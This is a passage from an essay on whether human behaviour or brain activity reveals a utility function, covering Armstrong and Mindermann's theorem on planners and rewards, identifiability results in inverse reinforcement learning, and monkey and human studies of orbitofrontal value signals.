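If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person chooses the best option more reliably. When β is 1 and one of two options has an expected utility higher by 1, the person picks that option about 73 per cent of the time. Including β adds only one parameter to the model, and it accounts for slips and for people who change their minds between two nearly equal options.

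But this model cannot explain every pattern, because a person it describes still chooses the better of two options more than half the time. It therefore cannot produce the cycles that Tversky reported, if they were more than chance. Nor can it produce the usual Allais result. The difference in expected utility between A and B is the same as that between C and D, so a person with a fixed β should choose A over B as often as C over D. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, the corresponding figures were 82 and 17 per cent. Even where errors do fit the data, they sometimes have to be very frequent. Regenwetter and colleagues cite an attempt to explain cyclical choices as errors around transitive preferences that needed estimated error rates of more than 25 per cent. A theory that allowed rates near 50 per cent would describe a person who chooses almost at random.

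A more flexible repair is to let utility depend on circumstances as well as outcomes. Choi and colleagues write such a function for their two accounts as U(x₁, x₂; ω), where ω stands for something the experimenter does not observe, such as a reference point. If ω stays fixed throughout the experiment, the person's choices will still satisfy GARP. If it changes from one choice to the next, they may not. An observer who could identify and measure ω could use the function to predict choices, just as one can predict the adviser's choice of meeting place from her location. Otherwise, an observer can explain any contradiction by supposing that ω changed.

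## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person values

Experiments show that people's choices often fail to fit a utility function over prizes and probabilities. But if an outcome can also include the circumstances of the choice, any behaviour fits some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to each action a person takes in the situation where they take it, and 0 to every alternative. Even Tversky's student, whose choices ran in a cycle from gamble a to gamble e and back, maximises this function, because it assigns 1 to taking a when the alternative is b and 0 to taking a when the alternative is e. If the situation includes the date, the function also fits the days on which the student chose differently.

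A function built this way gives no information about the student. Nobody can write it down without already knowing the choices, so it predicts nothing new. It also rules nothing out, since the same method would have produced a function for the opposite choices. It counts every mistake as a success, so a cook who accidentally leaves the gas on scores 1 for doing so. The method works even for objects. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* asked what the values of a pen were, given that it leaves marks on paper until someone presses a button and the tip retracts. Someone replying in the same thread compared such functions to the epicycles of old astronomy, which can model any solar system as if everything in it circled a single planet.

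The claim that people have a utility function is therefore interesting only if the function is much more compact than a record of what they do, or if it captures what they are trying to do. Both conditions require describing a person as having goals and pursuing them with varying success. Steiner's examples are about what happens to such descriptions as they have to cover more situations.

### Thermostats, fruit and heroin

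The thermostat described earlier seems to want the whole house warm until someone blocks the upstairs vents. An observer can revise the description to cover both cases, for instance by saying that the thermostat wants the air around its sensor to be warm enough. That description fails if someone replaces the sensor with a battery. Steiner's final revision is that the thermostat wants to increase its output signal whenever the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial. This holds in any house and on a workbench, but the word "wants" no longer adds anything, since the observer could drop it and predict the thermostat with physics.

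Steiner then applies the same analysis to himself. In the environment of his distant ancestors, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If Doritos are available, he eats those instead, so an observer has to describe what he wants more broadly, for example as food that tastes good. If someone pumps heroin into his brain, he will behave like someone who wants more heroin. An observer could predict this from his anatomy and chemistry, but not from his desire for food that tastes good.

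Each description works only within some range of environments, and each wider range needs a more mechanical description. Steiner argues that the move from fruit to Doritos shows that the environment has gone beyond the conditions in which "he wants fruit" was a good model, not that fruit had been serving a deeper value. An observer also cannot find the real values by choosing the description that works in the widest range of environments, because that is the physical description, which contains no wants.

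Someone who believes in True Values might say that a person values food that tastes good, which includes both fruit and Doritos, and that heroin injures him rather than showing what he wants. Most people would probably agree about the heroin. But another observer could say that he valued health all along and that Doritos exploit a weakness in how he pursues it. Both accounts fit every meal he eats. A commenter on Steiner's post granted that some levels of description suit our purposes better than others. If we want to extend how we ordinarily talk about "our values", a chemical description is almost certainly the wrong one. This is a reason to prefer one level, but it depends on what we want the description for.

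### The agent with three buttons

The question in the heroin case is whether the drug reveals, changes, or overrides what a person wants. Armstrong's post reduces the problem to an agent, H, in a world with three buttons. H can press B(0) or B(1), and an outside observer can press X. H's entire program is to start by pressing B(0) every turn, switch to the other button whenever the observer presses X, and shut off after a fixed number of turns.

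Suppose H runs for ten turns and the observer presses X once, after the sixth. H presses B(0) six times and B(1) four times. At least three accounts of what H values fit this behaviour:

| What H values | H's score | Best possible score | What pressing X did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing B(0) | 6 | 10 | Overrode H's wishes, like coercive brain surgery |
| Pressing B(1) | 4 | 10 | Released H from a constraint, like an annoying social obligation |
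| Pressing B(0) before X and B(1) after it | 10 | 10 | Changed which button H enjoys |

More observation would not help, because the observer already knows what H will do in every case. Only the last account makes H fully rational, so an observer who assumes rationality will choose it, but nothing in H's program supports that assumption.

Critics in the comments objected that H resembles a person even less than a thermostat does. One of them argued that a reward function applies only to something that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the best, as a chess computer does. Armstrong answered that H was an example and not a proof, and that chess programs raise the same question. If a program never gives up its bishops, its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and it overestimates what bishops are worth. He also thought that many human values, especially ones people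 have not examined, respond to random considerations much as H responds to X. The critics are right that H alone proves nothing about people. The chess program is a better comparison, because it calculates consequences and its behaviour still fits two different accounts of its goal.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in general terms. A policy, π, specifies what a person does in every situation. A reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation and stands for what the person wants. A planner, p, turns wants into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if

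p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann set aside the problem of limited data by assuming that the observer knows the person's complete policy π, which describes how the person would act in every situation. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Every reward function is therefore a possible account of what the person wants.

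Three of the compatible pairs are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. Imagine a woman who never smokes at home but always smokes at parties:

| Planner and reward | In symbols | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect planner, with a reward for whatever she does | (p_g, R_π) | She wants to abstain at home and smoke at parties, and never makes a mistake |
| An indifferent planner, with no reward | (p_π, 0) | She wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever she wanted |
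| A reversed planner, with the reversed reward | (−p_g, −R_π) | She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always fails |

Here R_π is the function from the start of this section, which gives 1 to the action she takes and 0 to the others. The planner p_g always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so p_g(R_π) = π. The reversed planner −p does with R whatever p would do with −R. Applying it to a reversed reward brings back the original behaviour, because the two minus signs cancel:

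−p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

Most people would say instead that she wants to be healthy and gives in to temptation at parties. This explanation also fits her behaviour, but so does the opposite one, in which she wants to ruin her health and fails whenever she is at home.

This ambiguity is worse than the freedom to rescale a utility function, which leaves every preference unchanged. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, the choice between two theories with identical predictions makes no practical difference. With preferences, the choice matters to anyone who intends to act on them. A friend should offer the woman a cigarette on one account of her preferences, but help her avoid parties on another. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper could do without knowing the true reward function. They measure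 this by regret, the difference between what the best course of action would have achieved and what the chosen one achieves. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which the regret is at least half the maximum possible.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists regularly face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't rule out the hypothesis that the woman wants the opposite of everything she does. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object.

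Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward can calculate the person's behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra piece of program. So for every compatible pair,

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a small constant. In the other direction, anyone who has the person's behaviour can write down a degenerate pair with a short extra piece of program. For the indifferent planner,

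K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c.

Together, these imply that the indifferent pair is at most 2c longer than the simplest compatible pair. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs. A degenerate pair contains little besides the person's behaviour, which every compatible pair must also contain. Reversing a sensible pair adds only two minus signs, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite.

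Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify how large each bias is in each situation and label it as an error. In experiments on anchoring, for instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people offered for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people gave different answers about which choices in the Allais paradox were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for the other side. Anyone who divides behaviour into wants and errors therefore adds information from their own culture and history that the behaviour did not contain.

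Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture, and say that defining a sensible pair precisely would probably already solve the problem. The negative conclusion does not depend on the conjecture, because even if no pair were simpler than the sensible one, the degenerate pairs would be almost as simple, and so would the reverse of the sensible pair.

A more serious reservation is that the constant c depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character name "0" and every other pair takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. Still, a language designed to favour sensible accounts of people would have the answer built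 into it. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem. Nor does requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, because one can divide the behaviour between them in any proportion.

On this view, an observer needs a "normative assumption", an assumption about what people want or how well they pursue it that observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The assumption can be modest. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a small child who is repeatedly offered a cupcake and a cricket. At first the child eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time the child reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. If we assume only that people tend to learn from experience, we can conclude that the child prefers the cupcake,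 without assuming that the child was ever fully rational. The behaviour would also fit a child who wants crickets and gets steadily worse at choosing them, but few people would take this possibility seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann take people's agreement on such judgements as a sign that people share normative assumptions.

### What observers can learn if they assume a planner

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming a planner in advance. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, described earlier for single choices. For a person who makes a series of decisions, the probability of taking action a in situation s is

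P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)).

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in s and choosing as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards discounted. The sum is over all actions available in s.

This rule allows an observer to work backwards from behaviour to values. If a commuter takes the train three times as often as the bus, then

β × [Q(train) − Q(bus)] = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

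If β is 1, the train is better for her by about 1.1. If β is 2, it is better by about 0.55. If β is −1, the bus is better by about 1.1, and she is choosing badly. A negative β makes her a reversed planner like the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Researchers exclude this possibility by assuming β is positive, which is very plausible for commuters, but the journeys do not establish it.

Even with the planner fixed, behaviour narrows the reward function down only to a set of candidates, which is called partial identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares sources of data by which changes to a reward function leave the data the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational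 person determines the reward function except for two kinds of change, which leave the behaviour the same.

One of these changes, potential shaping, gives each situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the person discounts each step into the future. If the station's number is positive, the commuter gains extra reward on arriving there and loses the same amount, after discounting, when she leaves. Over a series of steps the additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting point, which she cannot change.

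The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a bet succeeds half the time. One person gets 10 from success and 0 from failure, while another gets 5 either way. The bet is worth 5 to both, so they take it equally often.

Neither change matters as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate show that all the reward functions compatible with a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour rank every policy in the same order. An observer would learn less from someone who always chose perfectly. If the commuter took the train every day, the observer would know that it was her best option but not whether she preferred the bus to walking. The observer can infer the rest of her ranking because she occasionally takes the bus.

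In a new environment this guarantee disappears. If the bet starts to succeed nine times out of ten, it is worth 9 to the person who cares about success and still 5 to the other. If the alternative is a sure reward of 7, the first should now take the bet and the second should refuse it, even though nothing in their earlier behaviour distinguished them. Skalse and Abate prove that, however slightly the results of actions change, the old behaviour is compatible with reward functions that disagree about the new environment as much as the proof's measure of distance allows. A change in the discount factor has the same effect in all but trivial environments. These are worst cases, and an observer who made sensible guesses might do much better. But they express mathematically Steiner's point about the vents and the Doritos, that a description of wants can fit one environment completely and still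 not determine what the person would prefer in another.

All of this assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann rule. Skalse and Abate also worked out how wrong the rule can be before it misleads an observer. If the observer only needs to know which policy is best for the person, the rule works as long as the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. If the observer needs the whole ranking of policies, the rule can be wrong only about the size of β. Small errors about how a person discounts the future or how actions lead to results can produce large errors in the inferred reward function.

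Errors about discounting are likely, because most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount exponentially, by a constant factor per step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive behavioural research that favours hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). In their example, k is 1. Someone can buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1, then exercise, at −16, and then enjoy the benefits, at 30. Going home is worth 0. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

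−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so the person buys the membership. Once the exercise is the next step, the rest of the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

so the person goes home. An exponential discounter would never do this, because for them the plan is worth starting only if the exercise will still be worth doing when the time comes.

When this person buys the gym membership, they want to exercise later, but once they own it, they want to go home, so it is unclear what satisfying their preferences would mean. Skalse and Abate built several versions of the Boltzmann rule for people who discount the future this way, and showed that in general behaviour does not reveal enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy.

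These results are more encouraging than the theorem about planners, since they show that an observer can infer a great deal from behaviour with the right assumptions about how a person decides. But they all assume that the person has a reward function and address only how much behaviour reveals about it, so they cannot be evidence that anyone has one.

### Hard to infer, or not there?

A reader called Veedrac objected to the argument from simplicity, and Armstrong (2019) quotes and answers the objection in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. Two minus signs add little complexity on paper, but a person is a physical thing. Veedrac's objection was that Armstrong and Mindermann had not shown that simplicity fails to distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome with reversed competence. A brain that wanted starvation, worked out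 how to achieve it and then did the opposite would seem to need an extra part that an ordinary hungry brain doesn't have.

Armstrong replied that a statement about someone's preferences is an interpretation adopted for some purpose, not a fact about the world. People adopt Dennett's intentional stance to predict behaviour, and what Armstrong calls the preference stance to find out what would satisfy a person. He suggests that the ordinary account of other people feels like a plain fact because evolution gave everyone similar mechanisms for empathy, which also yield decent predictions. But the account is easy to use because of how human brains work. Similarly, "Thor is angry" comes more naturally to people than electromagnetism as an explanation of thunder, although it is far more complex for anyone without a human brain. A machine without these mechanisms for empathy could predict people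 perfectly and still conclude that they were fully rational, and Armstrong maintains that it would not be wrong.

The reply succeeds against one version of Veedrac's objection. If we have one physical person and two descriptions of her wants, we can't use the simplicity of the physics to choose between them, because the physics is the same. The reply is less convincing if wants and planning correspond to different parts or processes in the brain. Then the two descriptions imply different brains, and one of them may be false. When Armstrong says that preferences are only an interpretation, he assumes there is no such correspondence, which the theorem doesn't prove. Another reader pointed out that similar reasoning would show that computers have no files, since a complete simulation of the machine's physics would never need to mention them. But files do exist, as patterns we can pick out with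 a suitable description. Preferences might exist in the same way, though people agree much more easily on what is in a folder than on what somebody really wants.

The other objection came from a commenter on the opening post of Steiner's series. Steiner had argued there that extracting a person's values always involves choices, such as which atoms count as part of the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend their preferences to new situations. Different choices give different values, and none is privileged. The commenter replied that this shows a good description of someone's values is hard to find, not that none exists. Nobody disputes that a simple model of beliefs and desires will describe a person imperfectly. The controversial claim would be that no such model comes close, and the commenter thought Steiner had not argued for it.

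Steiner answered that he was mainly opposing a naive picture in which people have a utility function and one can judge a machine by comparing its results with that function. He wanted a way to say that a machine had gone wrong without assuming such a standard. The commenter found this confusing because it treated the picture as false for being hard to apply, and Steiner accepted that he needed to make his claim clearer. His reply is a weak answer to the objection, since a standard may exist even if it is useless in practice.

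The theorem about planners gives Steiner a better answer than his own. When something is merely hard to infer, more data of the same sort usually helps, as when a biologist catches more fish to estimate how many are in a lake. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so there is no more behavioural data to collect. If there is a fact about which values are the person's own, it is therefore not a fact about behaviour. It could be a fact about the brain, or about what the person would endorse after ideal reflection, which some people propose as the tie-breaker. The theorem excludes neither possibility, so it cannot by itself establish that people have no True Values.

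Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which examining a person's reasoning does help show what they value. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold, or call and compare hands, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

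Suppose that Alice is a computer program and we can read it. If the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, Alice is after the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is below one half, she is after Bob. If Alice were human, we would normally watch what she did on other occasions, such as when she knew Bob's cards, but we would interpret her behaviour using our usual assumptions about people. Reading the program also requires an assumption, that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents the chance of winning. The variables in a brain have no labels, so a neuroscientist who finds activity that rises and falls with the value of an option must still show that the brain uses it as a value.

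## Whether the brain computes a single measure of value

Neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, developed around the idea that the brain compares all options, whether food, money or companionship, on a single scale of value, which researchers call a "common currency". If brains contain one, a person's values are more than an interpretation of their behaviour, and an observer could in principle measure them.

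### Recordings from monkeys choosing juice

In *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts and recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. The monkeys' choices gave an exchange rate between the juices. In one example, a drop of the preferred juice, A, was worth 4.1 drops of the other juice, B, so the monkey would usually take one drop of A over three of B, but six of B over one of A.

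*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes the three types of cell that the experiment found. "Offer value" cells responded to the value of one particular juice. "Chosen value" cells responded to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, so at the exchange rate above, these cells would fire about equally for one drop of A and four drops of B. "Taste" cells indicated only which juice the monkey chose. These three variables explained the cells' activity better than many others the experimenters tried, including the total value of the offers and the difference between them. The cells were not just preparing an eye movement, because their responses did not depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared on or which way the monkey had to look to get it.

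Other experiments added delay, effort and risk to the trade-off, and the cells' activity reflected these too. In one experiment, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and orbitofrontal activity varied with the rate at which they made this exchange.

A signal that tracks value might still play no part in choice, so researchers also study what happens when the orbitofrontal cortex is damaged. Healthy monkeys that have eaten their fill of one food switch to another, but monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex do so much less. Nathalie Camille and colleagues found that people with orbitofrontal damage made more cyclical choices between foods than healthy people did. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare values at all. That seems too strong, because monkeys with such damage kept their basic food preferences,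 and choices that had only become more erratic would also form more cycles.

Electrical stimulation gives more specific evidence. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that a weak current in the region disrupted the comparison of the two juices without changing the value of either offer. Together with earlier work causally linking offer value cells to choices, this is good evidence that monkeys use these signals to choose between juices.

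### Value signals in human brains

Most human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of single cells. In 2013, Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable published a meta-analysis of such experiments. According to *Do Political and Economic Choices Rely on Common Neural Substrates?*, the meta-analysis covered more than 200 studies and found regions whose activity was consistently related to the value people placed on their options.

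In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) emphasises two brain regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Their activity increases with the expected value of what people see, whether food, money, an attractive face or a moral outcome. It also predicts how people trade these things against each other.

Two other meta-analyses give reasons to be cautious about what the activity means. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, combined results from 466 experiments and found that the value regions overlap considerably with the "default mode network", areas that are more active when people are not working on an external task. A region in both networks may do something more general than valuing. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues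 (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, warn that pooling very different tasks could distort the list of regions involved. They limited their analysis to experiments using an auction in which people state the most they would pay and a random draw sets the price. Bidders buy only if the price is no higher than their bid, so they have no reason to misstate the most they would pay.

Sripada also gives a theoretical argument for a common currency. Without one, the brain would need another way to store the trade-offs between very different goods. Storing a separate exchange rate for each pair of 100 goods would take 4,950 rates, and many would need changing whenever one good became more or less useful. With a common scale, the brain needs only 100 values and can revise just one when a good's usefulness changes. A common scale would therefore be efficient, but a method that uses fewer resources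 and works well enough might have evolved instead.

### The case against a value signal

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to, but deny that it usually chooses this way. An orange and a car meet different needs, and a thirsty person takes the orange without working out what either is worth.

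Hayden and Niv's main criticism of the recordings is that anything that influences choice will be correlated with value. A valuable option attracts attention, prompts quicker movements and causes more surprise when it arrives unexpectedly, and all of these affect activity in the supposed value regions. Cells may also respond to what an option is rather than how good it is. Suppose a cell fires at an arbitrary rate for each of three juices. Of the six possible orders of those rates, one matches the monkey's ranking and another reverses it, so by chance about a third of such cells would appear to track value, some positively and some negatively. Hayden and Niv point out that orbitofrontal recordings do contain both kinds of cell, along with a majority unrelated to value. This objection is weaker against the juice experiments, which varied the amount of each juice as well as its identity and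 found that responses rose or fell roughly in a straight line with value.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If cells encode value on a scale with real units, they should respond the same way to two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice, presented together for the first time, as to a single offer of 0.2 millilitres. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tried this. They would also require the response to stay the same when an experimenter changes someone's preference without changing what the option is worth, for example by repeatedly drawing attention to it. So far, orbitofrontal activity has changed with the preference. A defender of value coding could reply that the attention changed the value itself, and Hayden and Niv admit that there is no independent measure of value to check this against.

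They propose instead that people learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In an "actor-critic" algorithm, the critic predicts how much reward a situation will bring. The actor holds a weight for each action and strengthens it when the result is better than the critic predicted. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor's weights may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor then always chooses an action that brings the most juice, but its weights no longer show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

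Some human learning resembles this. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues taught people which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. They then offered a choice between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. People tended to choose the losing option, which had been the right choice in its pair. Someone who had learned the options' values on a common scale would not do this. The brain might have valued each option relative to its pair, but then the values would not be on one scale either.

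Sripada replies that the actor-critic algorithm still depends on a common currency, because to adjust its weights it has to add up different kinds of reward, such as food and safety, into a single number. The algorithm needs this currency for learning, but not necessarily for choosing. Hayden and Niv had already accepted that such algorithms need rewards that can be added, so the two sides disagree less about the algorithm than about what to call a common currency. This disagreement matters to whether people have a utility function, because a person who has only the actor's weights when choosing has no record of how much better one outcome is than another.

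### Choosing by comparison alone

In "Does the Brain Calculate Value?" (2011), Ivo Vlaev, Nick Chater, Neil Stewart and Gordon Brown arranged theories of choice on a spectrum. At one end, the brain values each option separately and then compares the values. In the middle, it computes values that depend on the other options. At the other end, it compares options directly, without computing values. They judged that the evidence was moving researchers towards theories based on comparison.

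In 2006, Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed a theory of this last kind, called decision by sampling. In this theory, a person judges a price, a wage or a delay by comparing it with others from memory or the surroundings. Each comparison shows which is larger but not by how much.

A simplified version shows how such comparisons can produce choices that look like maximisation. A woman looking for a flat remembers five rents, €600, €750, €800, €850 and €950, and five commutes, of 15, 25, 30, 45 and 60 minutes. She picks one of these ten figures at random and checks it against the two flats she is considering. If only one flat beats the remembered figure, she takes that flat. Otherwise she picks another figure.

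| Flat | Rent | Commute | Remembered rents it beats | Remembered commutes it beats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €700 | 40 minutes | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B | €900 | 20 minutes | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | €820 | 35 minutes | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Three remembered rents favour A over B and two remembered commutes favour B over A, so she chooses A 60 per cent of the time. She chooses B over C two-thirds of the time, and always chooses A over C. She stops at the first comparison that favours one flat over the other, and never calculates the totals in the last column. But an economist who saw only her choices could describe her as maximising a utility function, with occasional mistakes, and use those totals as the utilities.

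Her apparent utility function also depends on what she happens to remember. Suppose that after a week of viewings, the commutes she remembers are 22, 25, 30, 35 and 38 minutes. All five now favour B, while three rents favour A, so she chooses B about 63 per cent of the time, even though neither flat has changed and she has not decided that time matters more to her than money.

In the full theory of decision by sampling, people count the favourable comparisons afresh for each decision, from whatever sample comes to mind. A defender of common currencies could still call this count a value. Sripada classes decision by sampling as an alternative to a common currency, because the process encodes which option is better but not how much better. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, also favour theories based on rank, and argue that people have no universal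 scale of value.

Sripada concedes a similar point about heuristics, the shortcuts people use in complicated decisions. A person using the "priority heuristic" compares options on the most important feature, goes on to the next only if the difference is too small to matter, and never works out an overall value for any option. Sripada argues that people nevertheless use value to decide which shortcut to use, weighing its likely accuracy against the time and effort it takes. Some experiments support this, though he does not consider them decisive. Even if he is right, knowing the value a person assigns to a shortcut doesn't show how that person ranks the outcomes.

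### When the other options change the signal

The brain's signal for an outcome could serve as a utility function only if it stayed the same when the alternatives changed. But in 1999, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found orbitofrontal cells that responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv conclude that such cells encode which option the animal prefers, which is the result of a comparison rather than an input to it.

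In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported the opposite result. When they mixed choices between three pairs of juices in one session, the neural response to a juice typically did not depend on the juice offered with it. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that this stability may explain why people's and animals' choices are usually transitive.

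Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reconcile the two findings through "range adaptation". A cell can fire only so fast, but the things an animal values may differ enormously in worth, so the cell adjusts its sensitivity to the values currently available. As a simple model, let

firing rate = 5 + 20 × (value of the offer ÷ highest value available).

An offer worth 2 produces 15 spikes a second when the best offer is worth 4, but only 9 when the best offer is worth 10. The cells seem to take at least 10 to 20 trials to adjust fully to a new range. Tremblay and Schultz gave their monkeys the same pair of rewards for many trials in a row, so the cells had time to adapt to each pair. When the pairs are mixed, the range stays the same from one trial to the next.

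If a monkey's brain compared firing rates directly, range adaptation would change the monkey's preferences whenever the range of offers changed. Under the same formula, 15 spikes a second means a value of 2 for a juice whose best offer is worth 4, but 5 for a juice whose best offer is worth 10. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that monkeys' preferences did not change in this way, and infers that a later stage of the decision corrects for the rescaling.

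This favours the idea that, for familiar juices, the brain preserves a real exchange rate. But no firing rate corresponds to a fixed outcome, so an observer would have to know the recent range of offers to interpret the signal. The signal also depends on timing. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other, and when the second appeared, many cells responded to the difference in value between them.

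Human choices can depend on which other options are available, in ways that no correction removes. Sripada discusses an employer choosing between a personable candidate and a hard-working one, whom people pick about equally often. If a third candidate applies who is very similar to the personable one, people pick the personable one about half as often as before, but they pick the hard-working one nearly as often. In one model, the employer's attention moves between personality and work ethic, and each comparison adds to a running score for every candidate. When attention is on personality, the two similar candidates split the advantage.

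Sripada uses this model to show that a common currency can coexist with inconsistent choices. The model does show this, because all the scores are on one scale. But the first candidate's score now depends on who else applied, so it isn't a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Sripada accepts this. He says the currency he defends is a mechanism that produces choices, whereas the utility function of economics summarises choices that are already consistent.

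### Reward is not utility

Theories of reinforcement learning in the brain use three quantities that are easy to confuse with utility. Reward, r, is the immediate signal that an event such as a sip of juice produces. Value, V, is a prediction of the total reward to come from a situation. The prediction error, δ, measures how much better or worse things went than predicted:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

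where s is the old situation, s′ is the new one, and γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose a light comes on shortly before an animal receives juice worth 1. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces a prediction error of 1, and the animal raises the value it predicts when the light comes on. Once it predicts 1, the juice produces no error, and missing juice produces an error of −1. In the 1990s, researchers found that short bursts of activity in dopamine cells follow this pattern closely. The same juice produces a different dopamine signal depending on what the animal expected, so the signal cannot be the utility of the juice.

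The reward r looks more like a utility, since it may stay the same whatever the animal expects. But in the theory, reward trains behaviour by strengthening some tendencies and weakening others, and an animal can act on those tendencies without representing the reward or aiming at it. Reward also depends on what reaches the nervous system, while people care about things that never will. A father may want his daughter to be happy after his death. If he dies believing that she will be, he receives the same rewards whether or not he is right, but he would much prefer the future in which she is happy.

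In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) explains that animals cannot observe how their actions affect the number of their descendants, so evolution gave them rewards for things that used to help them reproduce, such as eating. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that people form from situations that brought rewards in the past and then come to value for their own sake. Even these learned values depend on the state of the body. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but when deprived of salt they start to want it, even before they have tasted it in that state and found that they now like it. "Wanting" and "liking" also involve separate processes in the brain, and an experimenter can suppress one without suppressing the other. Identifying a person's values with a single signal would therefore require choosing between wanting and liking.

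In a talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada defends a view on which reward is closer to a utility function. On this view, the rule that assigns rewards determines what matters to an agent for its own sake, and learning cannot change that rule because all learning is measured against it. People can still acquire new aims. A child who enjoys watching football with a parent may become attached to the team, whose wins then produce rewards of their own. Sripada leaves open whether people are agents of this kind. Even if they are, the rule would rank streams of a person's own rewards, so it would still rank the father's two futures equally. John Wentworth and David Lorell instead treat reward as evidence about what one values.

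### From a value signal to a utility function

If Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues are right, the brain computes a value for a good whenever that good matters to what the animal is doing. A complete utility function would have to cover far more, including outcomes that nobody has offered or imagined. A general procedure for valuing outcomes could cover those, but it would amount to a utility function only if it gave the same number however the question was asked. People who choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected do not seem to have such a procedure, at least for bets.

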